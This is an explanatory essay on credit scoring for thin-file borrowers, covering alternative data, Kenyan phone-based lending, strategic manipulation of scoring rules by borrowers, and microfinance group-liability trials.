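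The contents of the files mattered much more. Scores had an AUC of 72% for people with one or two accounts and 85% for people with ten to fourteen. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage. Such differences explained only 46% to 53% of the gap in accuracy.

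The unexplained half was concentrated among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some had missed payments to payday lenders, which often don't report to the main bureaus, but adding payday-loan records did not narrow the gap. Another possibility is that poorer and minority borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict from any records.

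To measure the effect of noise in credit scores, researchers simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for everyone. The approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap with other applicants. The rate for low-income applicants rose by only 0.8 points, partly because the better scores also identified people whom lenders had been approving by mistake. The simulation assumes that lenders compete until they break even and leaves each group's underlying risk of default unchanged.

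A second simulation removed the loan-to-value ratio, any soft information and everything else except the credit score. Wrongful refusals then rose more among the disadvantaged groups, because the other information had partly made up for their weak files.

Blattner and Nelson also describe a trap in which people who can't borrow never build the record that would let them borrow. A better algorithm would not fix this if it used the same files.

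### Bank accounts, rent and Upstart

Alternative data enters a score much as a loan history does. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how a model might reduce a year of account activity to a few numbers: average income, how much it fluctuates, regular commitments, how often the account is overdrawn, and what is left each month after essentials. The lender then fits the model to past loans, as Freddie Mac did for Loan Prospector. The Federal Reserve matches most parts of a conventional score to something in bank-account data.

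| Part of a conventional score | Weight | Counterpart in a bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Overdraft history |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Size of regular deposits and average balance |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Age of the account |
| New credit | 10% | Change in average balance |
| Mix of credit | 10% | None |

Lenders have long read bank statements for mortgages and business loans, but reading them by hand costs too much for small loans. A $500 loan at 36% a year, repaid in three instalments, earns the lender $30.30 in interest before expenses. Software can read the statements for almost nothing. It can also detect irregular earnings. The Kansas City Fed's *Give Me Some Credit* gives the example of an Uber driver who cashes out fares to a debit card.

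Much of the American evidence on account data comes from FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. According to the Federal Reserve's panel transcript *Unleashing a Financially Inclusive Future* (2025), FinRegLab's first study, in 2019, used data from several fintech and community lenders. Its *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) found that adding account data to credit bureau data made predictions more accurate and widened access to credit. Switching to machine learning helped more, and doing both worked best. Even a 4% increase in approvals would have meant about two million extra credit card accounts in 2023. But gaps in the data made it hard to measure the effect on people with little or no credit history, who are the main reason for wanting account data.

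Rent is also an obvious candidate for credit scoring, because a tenant who pays on time every month is already doing what a borrower has to do. But those payments count only if the landlord reports them or they appear in bank-account records.

Upstart, an online lending platform, also considers applicants' education and employment. Marco Di Maggio and Dimuthu Ratnadiwakara used its loan records to study "invisible primes", people with low credit scores and short credit histories who are nonetheless unlikely to default. The Federal Reserve cites their work as evidence that alternative data can find such borrowers. But the Fed classes education as non-financial data, so the study is at best partial support for using bank-account data. A platform's records also can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid.

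### What a furniture shop learned from its website

The German shop shipped furniture before payment, which was due within 14 days. Berg and colleagues obtained its records of 270,399 purchases from October 2015 to December 2016. They counted a purchase as a default if the customer ignored three reminders and the shop passed the debt to a collection agency.

For each order, the shop had the customer's credit bureau score, if one existed, and ten facts that any website can collect. They included the customer's device, operating system and email provider, the hour of purchase, whether the customer had arrived through an advertisement, and whether they had blocked tracking. The table gives default rates among customers with a bureau score.

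| Orders | Default rate |
|---|---|
| All | 0.94% |
| From a desktop computer | 0.74% |
| From a mobile phone | 2.14% |
| On Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| On Android | 1.79% |
| With a T-Online email address (a premium German provider) | 0.51% |
| With a Yahoo email address | 1.96% |
| Placed at night | 1.97% |
| With a typing error in the email address | 5.09% |

Combinations of facts separated customers by default rate more than single facts did. Mac users with a T-Online address defaulted on 0.36% of orders, and Android users with a Yahoo address on 4.30%. Berg and colleagues put all ten facts into a logistic regression, which adds up each fact's contribution to the logarithm of the odds of default. A typing error in the email address contributed 1.66, so it multiplied the odds by about 5.25.

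The bureau score alone had an AUC of 68.3%, the web data alone 69.6%, and the two together 73.6%. Combining them helped because they were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 10%. For the 15,591 orders from customers without a bureau score, the web data had an AUC of 72.2%, or 68.3% when tested on customers not used to fit the model. In the version published in 2020, Berg and colleagues add that using the web data reduced default rates.

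These are strong results for information that costs the shop almost nothing, but they come from a selected group of customers. The shop had already turned away anyone whose predicted default rate exceeded 10%, and the researchers kept only orders for which the shop had requested a bureau score, generally those above €100. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of "On the Rise of FinTechs"*, found the evidence convincing but raised minor doubts about the sample selection and what the results imply for long-term loans.

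Berg and colleagues partly address long-term loans. They followed customers who came back to the shop, on average more than a year later. When the web data had made a customer look riskier than the bureau score did, the bureau score tended to fall afterwards. The web data had therefore picked up something about the customer that lasted beyond a single unpaid purchase.

### Paying the rent and owning an iPhone

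Rent payments and account balances show that a person meets obligations or has the money to meet them. The hour of a purchase only correlates with repayment in past data. Berg and colleagues plausibly suggest that an iPhone is a sign of income and a late-night order a sign of weak self-control, but neither the phone nor the timing of the order is part of repaying a debt.

The difference matters once applicants know the rule. An applicant who learns that rent counts can improve her record by paying on time for a year, which a lender should welcome. But if the hour of an order counts, an applicant can just order in the afternoon, which leaves him no better able to pay. Berg and colleagues draw here on Michael Spence's theory of signalling. If bad risks can copy good ones without expense or effort, everyone ends up looking alike and the signal becomes worthless. The signal survives, and may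 even become more informative, if copying takes them enough money or effort.

An expensive signal isn't necessarily a good one. A new iPhone costs enough that few people would buy one to get a loan, but anyone who did would have less money left to repay it. Borrowers can manipulate account data too. Two friends could inflate their deposits by sending the same €1,000 back and forth. A detailed list of transactions also shows where people shop and what they spend on pleasure, so a lender can find weak correlates of repayment in account data as easily as on a website.

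The second kind of signal is also harder to contest. An applicant whose lender objects to her overdrafts can show that the bank made an error or that her employer paid her late. If the lender objects to her Android phone, she can dispute only the link between phone type and repayment, which is drawn from thousands of strangers' records that she cannot see. The Federal Reserve similarly distinguishes account data with a clear connection to creditworthiness from complex models whose variables may have a mathematical relationship to repayment but "no obvious nexus to creditworthiness".

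All this is a prediction from incentives. Berg and colleagues did not observe customers disguising themselves, and few people buying a wardrobe would suspect that their email address affected how they could pay. Phone-based lending in Kenya, where borrowers have more reason to guess at the rules, offers a better test. Berg and colleagues worried more that people who know lenders are watching will become afraid to express themselves online.

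### People who still leave no trace

In discussions of alternative data, the thin-file applicant tends to have regular wages, a lease and a bank account. The vegetable trader might have none of these. If she takes cash, rents a room from a cousin and buys her phone credit in small amounts, she leaves little data for a model to use. *Financial Inclusion in the United States* (2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that some people prefer to stay outside the financial system, while others face obstacles to joining it.

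These studies provide little evidence about such people. The German customers without a credit score had all bought furniture online and passed a basic check by another credit bureau. More than 90% of the mortgage applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data already had a loan or card on file.

Alternative data could even hurt the people it can't reach. Suppose half the people without a credit file have a 2% chance of default and the other half 8%. A lender who can't tell them apart treats each as a 5% risk. Once people with healthy accounts start sharing their bank data, the lender treats everyone who shares nothing as close to an 8% risk. That includes the trader, who may be a 2% risk but earns all her income in cash. Asking for consent protects borrowers less for the same reason, because a lender can infer risk from a refusal to share.

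### The rules in late 2026

American bank regulators encourage lenders to use alternative data, especially account data. Their main guidance, a joint statement from 2019, says that data about income and expenses may carry lower risks than other kinds. As recently as October 2026, Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Alternative Data* (2026) reprinted a Federal Reserve article that relies on this statement. In July 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that AI could widen access to credit further.

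The US government has meanwhile withdrawn guidance on what lenders must tell applicants they refuse. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to specific reasons. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that this applied even when a complex algorithm had made the decision. A later circular covered the proper use of the sample forms for giving reasons. The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with a bulletin on the reporting of rental information, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The duty in the Act remains, and the National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

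The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to say that the Act does not cover disparate impact. The change took effect on July 21, 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* defines disparate impact as liability for practices that look neutral but harm people in a protected group. Scoring borrowers by phone type or email provider could be such a practice if the type of phone people own varies with race. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading.

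The European Union's AI Act treats credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Providers and users of high-risk systems will have duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them days beforehand. The postponement covers AI used in credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

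The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers some protection. Member states had to apply its rules from November 20, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). When a lender assesses borrowers automatically, they can ask for a person to intervene, get a clear explanation, give their own view and request a review, according to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*. The European Parliament's summary says that lenders must base the assessment on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and may not use data from social networks. That wording clearly allows lenders to use bank statements, but it is harder to see how they could use the time of day at which someone ordered a sofa. The rules are two weeks old, and no court has had time to decide.

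## Credit scored from phone records in Kenya

Kenyan lenders have used phone records to score people for loans since 2012. The loans start at 100 shillings (about one US dollar). Customers borrow repeatedly and see their credit limits rise or fall, so they have more chance to work out the scoring rule than someone buying a wardrobe online. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) cites World Bank figures from 2025 showing that 32% of Kenyan adults borrowed from mobile-money providers, and 25% borrowed only from them.

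### From savings groups to loans by phone

Many Kenyans have long saved and borrowed through rotating savings and credit associations, groups whose members pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it. The members know one another and feel bound by their promises, but this leaves few records that a bank could use. British bankers in the colonial period (1895–1963) did not know potential African borrowers personally or have records on them. According to a 1961 World Bank report, they preferred to lend to Asian merchants, partly because they did not socialize with Africans and so could not tell which of them would repay. Microfinance lenders later drew on the savings groups' approach by having borrowers guarantee one another's loans.

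In 2007 the phone company Safaricom launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by phone. Five years later Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa added M-Shwari, which offered savings accounts and unsecured loans of up to 50,000 shillings ($500). Its scorecard used records of calls and airtime purchases, so a customer who had never borrowed could still get a score. Tala and Branch, two startups from Silicon Valley, followed in 2014 and 2015 with apps that gathered their own data from customers' phones.

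The Central Bank of Kenya brought such lenders under formal supervision in March 2022, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026). That November, the government launched its own digital lender, the Hustler Fund, for informal workers and small traders whom banks considered too risky. A new borrower could get as little as 500 shillings, repayable in 14 days.

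### Reading borrowers' text messages

Safaricom holds over 95% of Kenya's telecommunications and financial-technology data, and rival lenders have tried for more than a decade to get the company to share it, without success. But M-Pesa, Safaricom's mobile-money service, texts customers after every transaction, so much of the same information is on their phones, and lenders have learned to collect it from there.

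Daniel Mwesigwa lived in Nairobi from February to November 2025, interviewing 30 people, mostly in data science and finance, and following four startups that were building credit scores. He and his co-authors gave the startups invented names, calling the largest Moonshot.

In SMS scraping, a loan app asks for permission to read the phone's messages. Software then picks out alerts from M-Pesa, banks and other companies, extracts details such as the time, amount and other party, and assembles them into something like an M-Pesa statement. A product manager at a bank said that these apps "snoop" with the customer's permission, and admitted that the rebuilt statement isn't fully accurate. The head of another startup said her firm could produce a customer profile in 20 minutes, including existing loans, what the person could afford, whether they gambled and where they ate.

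Someone has to interpret the messages before any of this can work. An alert may record a payment to a business without showing whether the customer bought lunch or placed a bet. One of Moonshot's developers spent four hours reading transactions by hand, trying to work out how people earned and spent their money and whether they saved. A Silicon Valley startup that wanted to enter the Kenyan market sent a local contractor 50,000 messages to label using generic categories such as time, name, amount and utilities. The contractor suggested adding sports betting and food.

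The developers therefore put a good deal of informal knowledge into the score, standardizing it as they do, but they know only how Kenyans in general live and spend. Their labels let the software recognize from the vegetable trader's messages that she placed a bet, which her neighbours might not know. But the labels don't record that she kept paying her supplier through a bad season if she paid him in cash.

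The records can also belong to the wrong person. Phone companies reassign numbers that have gone unused for a period. A manager who had worked at one such company described numbers that had passed through six or seven owners, most of whom had taken digital loans. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that a new owner can inherit the previous owner's debt and even their credit bureau blacklisting.

### The customers with the most money

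A new lender has no past loans to help it predict who will default, so banks usually start with an "expert scorecard", in which experienced credit officers assign points to characteristics they believe matter. A consultant who had built scores in several African countries called this guesswork, "but expert guesswork". Once data scientists have enough past loans to fit a model, they usually keep fewer than 20 characteristics. Moonshot's developer dismissed other companies' boasts of using thousands as a "PR exercise".

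Moonshot's first model relied on how much money had flowed through a person's accounts in the past six months and, as the developer remembered it, how much their spending varied. The team assumed that someone who moved 1.5 million shillings would certainly repay a loan of 500, but only about 20% of borrowers repaid.

The developer said that people with a lot of money coming in weren't bothered by small penalties. He said they had loans from five or six lenders and paid each one when they felt like it. If he is right, the proxy measured ability to repay reasonably well, but these borrowers didn't make repayment a priority. No one tested this explanation, and there are others. People who handle 1.5 million shillings and still want to borrow 500 from an unfamiliar app may be in some kind of trouble that isn't visible in the total.

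Moonshot then ran surveys and focus groups to learn how borrowers thought about debt. It also began to vary loan limits instead of only approving or refusing loans. If two people could each afford to repay 20,000 shillings but one had a more worrying history, that person would start with a smaller limit and could work up to 20,000 by repaying. This reduces how much the lender can lose on a new borrower, but it also gives borrowers a reason to find out what raises their limits.

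### Customers who moved money to raise their limits

A data scientist at one of Kenya's large banks told Mwesigwa that when his bank based credit limits on account activity, customers realized that frequent use would raise their limits and ran more transactions through their accounts. The bank then added other characteristics to the model and capped how far activity alone could raise a limit. Its final score now gives 85% of the weight to the credit bureau's data and 15% to the bank's own, and the bank also checks what the account can support. A customer who can afford 1,500 shillings might be offered 1,000.

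The data scientist did not say how many customers had done this or whether defaults fell after the change. A bank that relies on the bureau to prevent gaming also goes back to using records that many new borrowers lack. A draft report for the World Bank, in circulation by July 2025, estimated that the bureaus' traditional data covered only 40% of Kenya's small businesses and that alternative data could raise this to 75%.

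Other evidence also suggests that borrowers respond to the rules. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, cite a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which getting a larger digital loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in their mobile-money accounts. They also recount a fraud, which Bloomberg reported in 2015, in which a man spent several months testing a lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. The savers and the fraudster both responded strategically, but the savers ended up with savings that could help them repay.

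Lenders find it hard to block fraudsters without hurting other people. Moonshot treats a phone as suspicious if it has sent 20 loan applications in ten days from four different numbers. It also tracks whether several people use the same phone to borrow. That is a sensible precaution against a fraudster with 30 SIM cards, but people in rural areas and poorer people in towns often share phones, and these are the customers the lenders say they want to reach.

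Mwesigwa and colleagues argue from cases like this that developers adjust their models until they are "safe for worlds", while people's lives are reshaped until the world is "safe for models". They have ample evidence for the first claim because they watched developers do it. For the second, they show that lenders treat ordinary habits as suspicious and press borrowers to become better debtors. They have much less evidence on whether borrowers comply, because the study reports mainly on lenders, and the customers who moved money through their accounts appear only in a banker's recollection.

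### How far a person will move

A short model shows when such responses do harm. Let *x* be the activity the lender can see, such as thousands of shillings passing through an account each week, and let x₀ be a person's natural level, before any lender scores it. The lender gives β points for each unit of *x*, so the score is βx. Moving away from x₀ takes effort, and each further unit takes more. The model in Björkegren and colleagues sets the total effort at (c/2)(x − x₀)², where a person with a low *c* finds it easy to change.

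If a point of score is worth one unit to her, she chooses *x* to maximize

βx − (c/2)(x − x₀)².

One more unit of activity earns her β and costs her c(x − x₀). She keeps going until the two are equal, which gives

x = x₀ + β/c.

She therefore moves further when the reward is larger and when changing is easier for her. Her natural level has no effect on how far she moves.

Suppose A has a natural level of 6 and a cost of 1, because her customers prefer to pay in cash and persuading each of them to use M-Pesa is a nuisance. B has a natural level of 5 and a cost of 0.25, because her brother will pass the same money back and forth with her. A is the better risk. The table shows the activity the lender sees at different values of β.

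| Reward (β) | A's activity | B's activity | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | A |
| 1/3 | 6.33 | 6.33 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7 | B |
| 1 | 7 | 9 | B |

The ranking flips at β = 1/3, where 6 + β equals 5 + 4β. Below that, both women's figures are inflated, but the lender still prefers the right one. This supports the bank's decision to limit the influence of account activity. If it cut β from 1 to 0.15, A's figure would be 6.15 and B's 5.6, and A would rank first again.

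The harm comes from the difference in the borrowers' costs. If both had a cost of 1, they would add the same amount to their figures at any β, and the lender could subtract it. Even then, the borrowers would have wasted their effort. With their actual costs, at β = 1, A spends 0.5 on raising her figure and B spends 2, and a lender who cares only about its own accuracy has no reason to count either amount.

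The distortion also grows faster than the useful part of the score as β increases. Substituting the response into βx gives βx₀ + β²/c, where the first term reflects what the lender wants to know and the second reflects how easily the person can change. Doubling β doubles the first term and quadruples the second. A characteristic that should get a heavy weight based on old data may therefore need a light one once people know about it.

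### Announcing a rule and learning from the response

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper of that name by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who treat it as a game in which the lender announces a rule and applicants then respond. A lender who understands the game works out how people would respond to each possible rule and chooses the one that will be most accurate after they have done so, rather than the one that best fits past applicants. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but gave an efficient method for certain kinds of cost, including the quadratic costs used here with a linear score.

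Many companies take the simpler approach of keeping the rule secret, waiting for it to deteriorate and refitting it to newer data. One large Kenyan bank updates its models for existing customers every month. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied this cycle in *Performative Prediction* (2020), whose title refers to predictions that change what they predict. This can happen without any gaming. For example, a lender that predicts a borrower will default may charge more for the loan, which makes default more likely. Roughly, Perdomo and colleagues found that refitting leads to a stable rule, meaning one that best fits the data it produces, when behaviour is not too sensitive to the rule.

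When behaviour is very sensitive to the decision rule, refitting can keep failing indefinitely. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a decision based on three behaviours, the most informative of which was also the easiest to change. Half the simulated people could change their behaviour ten times as easily as the others. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the original data and 4,198 once people responded to it. The first refit lowered the error to 1,491, the second raised it to 4,215, and the rule was still swinging between extremes after a thousand rounds. Each new rule looked accurate on the data used to fit it.

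A rule designed to anticipate how people would respond to it had an error of 7.27 on the original data, far worse than the standard rule, but only 6.86 in use. The researchers chose these numbers to show the danger clearly. In simulations based on behaviour they had measured in Kenya, repeatedly refitting the standard rule worked almost as well as the anticipating rule after about four rounds, then slowly got worse.

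To anticipate the response, however, a lender has to know *c*. Ordinary data show only x₀, because they record how people use their phones when that use doesn't affect their credit.

### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Björkegren and colleagues measured these costs in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. With the Busara Center, a research organization there, they built an app that resembled a digital lender's. It ran in the background and recorded over 1,000 facts about how each person used their phone. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to the app's estimate of another characteristic, such as income or intelligence.

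Every week the app offered each participant a "challenge". In control weeks the payment didn't depend on how participants used their phones, so the researchers could observe their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour at a randomly chosen rate, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call. Since x = x₀ + β/c, the cost *c* is the rate divided by the change in behaviour. If paying one shilling per text leads someone to send 25 more texts, *c* is 1/25, or 0.04.

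The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists the estimated cost of changing more than 60 behaviours. The table shows six of them, with the weekly increase the formula implies for a reward of one US cent, then worth about a shilling.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost (c) | Weekly increase for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
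| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| People called during working hours | 1.70 | 0.6 |
| People who call during working hours | 6.67 | 0.15 |

People could easily change how many texts they sent and also how many they received, presumably because people who send more texts get more replies. Changing the number of calls was harder, and getting additional people to call during the working day was much harder. Measures of how much a behaviour varied from day to day were also hard to change. Average battery level, which seemed an obscure thing for a lender to look at, was among the best predictors in the study and fairly easy to change.

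People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, though less than A and B do in the example. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it about 9% easier. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. If B found it twice as easy as A, instead of four times as easy, the ranking would hold until β reached 1.

The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and Busara staff, to predict how Kenyans would respond to such payments. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs, so they were somewhat informative but not accurate enough to spare a lender the expense of an experiment.

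### The price of publishing the rule

In the last part of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, for example, that they were high earners. Some of its rules for guessing were standard ones that used LASSO, a common method that discards weak predictors. Others were "strategy-robust", meaning the researchers fitted them to the behaviour they expected once people knew the rule. Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the formula and got a calculator that showed what each change in their behaviour would earn them.

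The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each call made, subtracted 0.395 for each text sent and added 0.065 for each text received. The strategy-robust rule added 0.542 cents for each call made and subtracted only 0.107 for each text sent. It had no separate term for texts received, but it subtracted 0.121 for each text sent or received in the evening, a count that people found harder to change.

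The researchers measured accuracy by the typical gap between what they paid people and what they would have paid if they had known people's true characteristics. The figures are averages across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Publishing the strategy-robust rule instead resulted in an error 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports this second increase as about 8%. The robust rule performed about 11% worse when published than when secret.

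The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is unlikely to be due to chance for all the characteristics combined, but it could be for income alone. The phone data were weak predictors to begin with, accounting for about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence. A lender might see larger losses if its score were more accurate and its borrowers wanted more than a few dollars. The experiment also covered only behaviour that does not improve the outcome being predicted. Making more phone calls, for example, does not raise a person's income.

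Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well in this experiment. When participants knew only the goal, their behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of the cases the researchers estimated, and in the opposite direction in most of the rest. When they saw the formula, it moved in the rewarded direction in 75.4%. Participants who tried to look rich without seeing the formula mostly guessed wrong, but they had little chance to learn, because the researchers made sure that nobody who had seen a formula later faced a secret rule for the same characteristic. By contrast, a borrower who takes a loan every month gets feedback each time her limit changes, and the man with 30 SIM cards was able to experiment on his own.

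Lenders can explain a credit score to borrowers without ruining it. A lender that plans for disclosure loses some accuracy, but in this experiment it lost less than half as much as an unprepared lender would have.

### Loans that people repay, and loans they don't

Phone-based credit has helped some households through bad times. Kanziga and colleagues summarize a 2019 study by Prashant Bharadwaj and colleagues of M-Shwari, which uses airtime and call records to score people a bank manager might never have met. In the study, 34% of eligible people took a loan. The loans added to other borrowing rather than replacing it, and they made people about 6 percentage points less likely to forgo essential spending after a loss of income or a similar shock.

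The lending apps have a worse reputation. Critics have accused them of charging over 100% interest a year, shaming late payers in public and misusing personal data. Some borrowers change SIM cards to escape a debt. Others repay one app with a loan from another, which can make them look reliable to the app they repay while their debts grow. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite default rates on digital loans as high as 40%.

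Lenders seem to have accepted that scores can only partly solve this problem. A product manager at a bank said that 20% to 30% of new mass-market borrowers default, and that a good scorecard might reduce this to 10% or 15%. The rest repay and borrow again, and the lender uses the profit on them to cover the losses. He had seen scorecards achieve excellent Gini coefficients (2 × AUC − 1) of 0.80 to 0.85 in tests, followed by default rates of 15% to 30%.

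Mwesigwa and his co-authors take this as a sign that the true Gini must have been far lower. They may be right, but the figures don't prove it, because the Gini, like the AUC, measures how well a score ranks applicants, not how many will default. A lender that approves many applicants in order to grow can have many defaults even with an accurate score. Suppose 40 out of 100 applicants would default and a lender with a perfect score, whose Gini is 1, approves the best 75. It lends to all 60 good borrowers and 15 bad ones, and 20% of its loans fail.

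Lenders also report defaults to Kenya's credit bureaus. The bureaus began collecting reports from digital lenders as well as banks, and by 2020 they had negative listings for more than 2.6 million people. About 15% of them, or nearly 400,000, owed less than two dollars. A listing stays on file for seven years, according to Susan Mang'eni, the senior official responsible for small businesses. The bureaus were supposed to help lenders recognize good borrowers, but lenders have often used them to punish people who default, and a debt of less than two dollars can prevent someone from getting much larger loans.

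An engineering manager at a phone company told Mwesigwa that people whom the credit bureaus had listed could still borrow from savings cooperatives, especially those attached to a church or neighbourhood, if they knew a director or loan officer. He thought such favours accounted for many of the country's bad loans. A defender of informal knowledge might reply that the directors and loan officers knew something about these borrowers that the bureaus didn't, but neither claim is backed by figures.

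The Hustler Fund tried to lend to people the existing scores excluded. The same manager said that its designers did not use two factors that other lenders relied on, sports betting and the amount of money passing through an account. He put repayment at "well below 40%", compared with about 60% for mobile loans generally. In 2025 the Kenya Human Rights Commission reported a default rate of 68.3% and called on the government to scrap the fund.

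The missing characteristics may not fully explain the defaults, because the fund also differed from private lenders in other ways. The president had announced that it would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus, so borrowers had less to lose by not paying. The manager said that the companies involved saw the fund as a political promise and never expected it to pay for itself. The fund also deliberately lent to people other lenders had turned away, who would probably have defaulted more often under any score. Mang'eni defended it in 2025 as a remedy for a market that had failed these people. By her count, it had 26 million borrowers, of whom 5 million were repaying "really well".

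## Microfinance groups and the repayment rate

Microfinance lenders, which spread from Bangladesh from the late 1970s, used hardly any records about their borrowers, whereas Kenya's digital lenders sought new records about people who had no credit file. The microfinance lenders lent to small groups of women who chose one another as partners and answered for one another's debts, so the women's knowledge of who was reliable took the place of a credit file. But the lenders also had to show donors and governments that the loans did some good, and for that they relied on the recorded repayment rate, the share of lending that borrowers repaid.

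### Answering for a neighbour's debt

The best known of these lenders is Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with its founder, Muhammad Yunus. *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) describes a similar programme run by the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines. Between 15 and 30 women from one community formed a "centre" and split into groups of five. They met every week and paid their instalments in front of one another. If a woman fell behind, the other four had to pay for her, and if they failed, the whole centre became responsible. First loans ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 pesos (about $18 to $90), and a woman who repaid could borrow more.

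Economists call this guarantee group liability. Maitreesh Ghatak explained in 2000 how it could help a lender that can't tell good risks from bad. Suppose half the borrowers in a village are safe and succeed in 90% of their ventures, while the other half are risky and succeed in 60%. Borrowers can repay only when they succeed, and the lender needs to get back 100 per loan on average. If it lends to each person separately, 75% of borrowers pay, so it has to charge 133. A safe borrower then pays 120 on average and a risky one 80. A safe borrower who can afford an average payment of only 117 stays away, although the lender would have lent to her at a price that reflected her own risk.

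Now suppose the lender puts borrowers in pairs, and a woman who succeeds must pay an extra 50 if her partner fails. Everyone prefers a safe partner, but safe borrowers value one more because they succeed more often, and so more often have to pay when a partner fails. Having a safe partner instead of a risky one saves a safe borrower 0.9 × 0.3 × 50 = 13.5 on average. It saves a risky borrower only 0.6 × 0.3 × 50 = 9, so she can't offer a safe borrower enough to compensate for the added risk. Safe borrowers therefore pair up with each other, and so do risky borrowers.

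| | Separate loans | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Charge to a borrower who succeeds | 133 | 122 |
| Extra charge if her partner fails | none | 50 |
| Average payment by a safe borrower | 120 | 114.6 |
| Average payment by a risky borrower | 80 | 85.4 |

The lender offers everyone the same terms, but risky borrowers end up paying more because their partners fail more often. The woman whose venture can afford 117 now borrows.

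Joseph Stiglitz had made a related argument in 1990 about how borrowers use their loans. A borrower who pays nothing when her venture fails may be tempted to take bigger risks, since the lender bears much of the loss. Group liability shifts part of that loss to her partners, who can see what she is buying and have reason to object if it is too risky. If they steer her towards safer ventures, fewer loans fail and the lender can charge less interest.

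In both arguments, the lender uses informal knowledge without collecting it, so nobody has to write "reliable" on a form or persuade head office that the word is meaningful.

The arrangement can also reduce repayment, as Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate showed in 1995. In the example, a woman who can raise 122 but not 172 would repay a loan of her own. If her partner defaults and the lender will cut them both off unless they settle the whole debt, she has no reason to pay anything. Giné and Karlan cite evidence of this from India, where a Muslim organization issued a fatwa that forced Muslims to default on their microfinance loans. Afterwards, 80% of the credit groups had repaid everything or nothing, compared with 20% of neighbourhoods.

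### Removing the guarantee

Lenders that used group liability usually also held public meetings and offered bigger loans to people who repaid, so their high repayment rates did not show which feature was responsible. In 2004 and 2005 Green Bank agreed to test the effect of group liability separately. Giné and Karlan randomly chose 80 of the bank's 169 centres on the island of Leyte, and the bank told the women in them that they no longer had to cover one another's debts. The researchers often saw them clap at the news. The women still met every week and paid in front of the group.

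Default did not rise over almost three years. The change reduced the share of a loan still unpaid at its due date by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.2. These women had chosen their partners under the old rule, so Ghatak's sorting could already have kept out risky borrowers. But women who joined after the change did not default more either.

In a second trial, Green Bank randomly assigned 124 new villages to loans with group liability, loans without it, or loans that dropped it after the first loan. Repayment was about the same in all three groups. This is weaker evidence because the bank opened centres in only 68 of the villages, and its loan officers were less willing to start lending where there was no group liability. If they avoided the riskiest villages, loans without group liability would look safer than they were. A trial in Mongolia also found no difference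 in repayment between group and individual loans, although its individual loans required collateral.

The guarantee did affect how much the women knew about each other. In the Leyte centres without it, members were less accurate about how many payments others had missed, and newer members were worse at predicting who would miss a payment. Ghatak and Stiglitz were right that liability gives people a reason to stay informed, but Green Bank got its money back without the guarantee.

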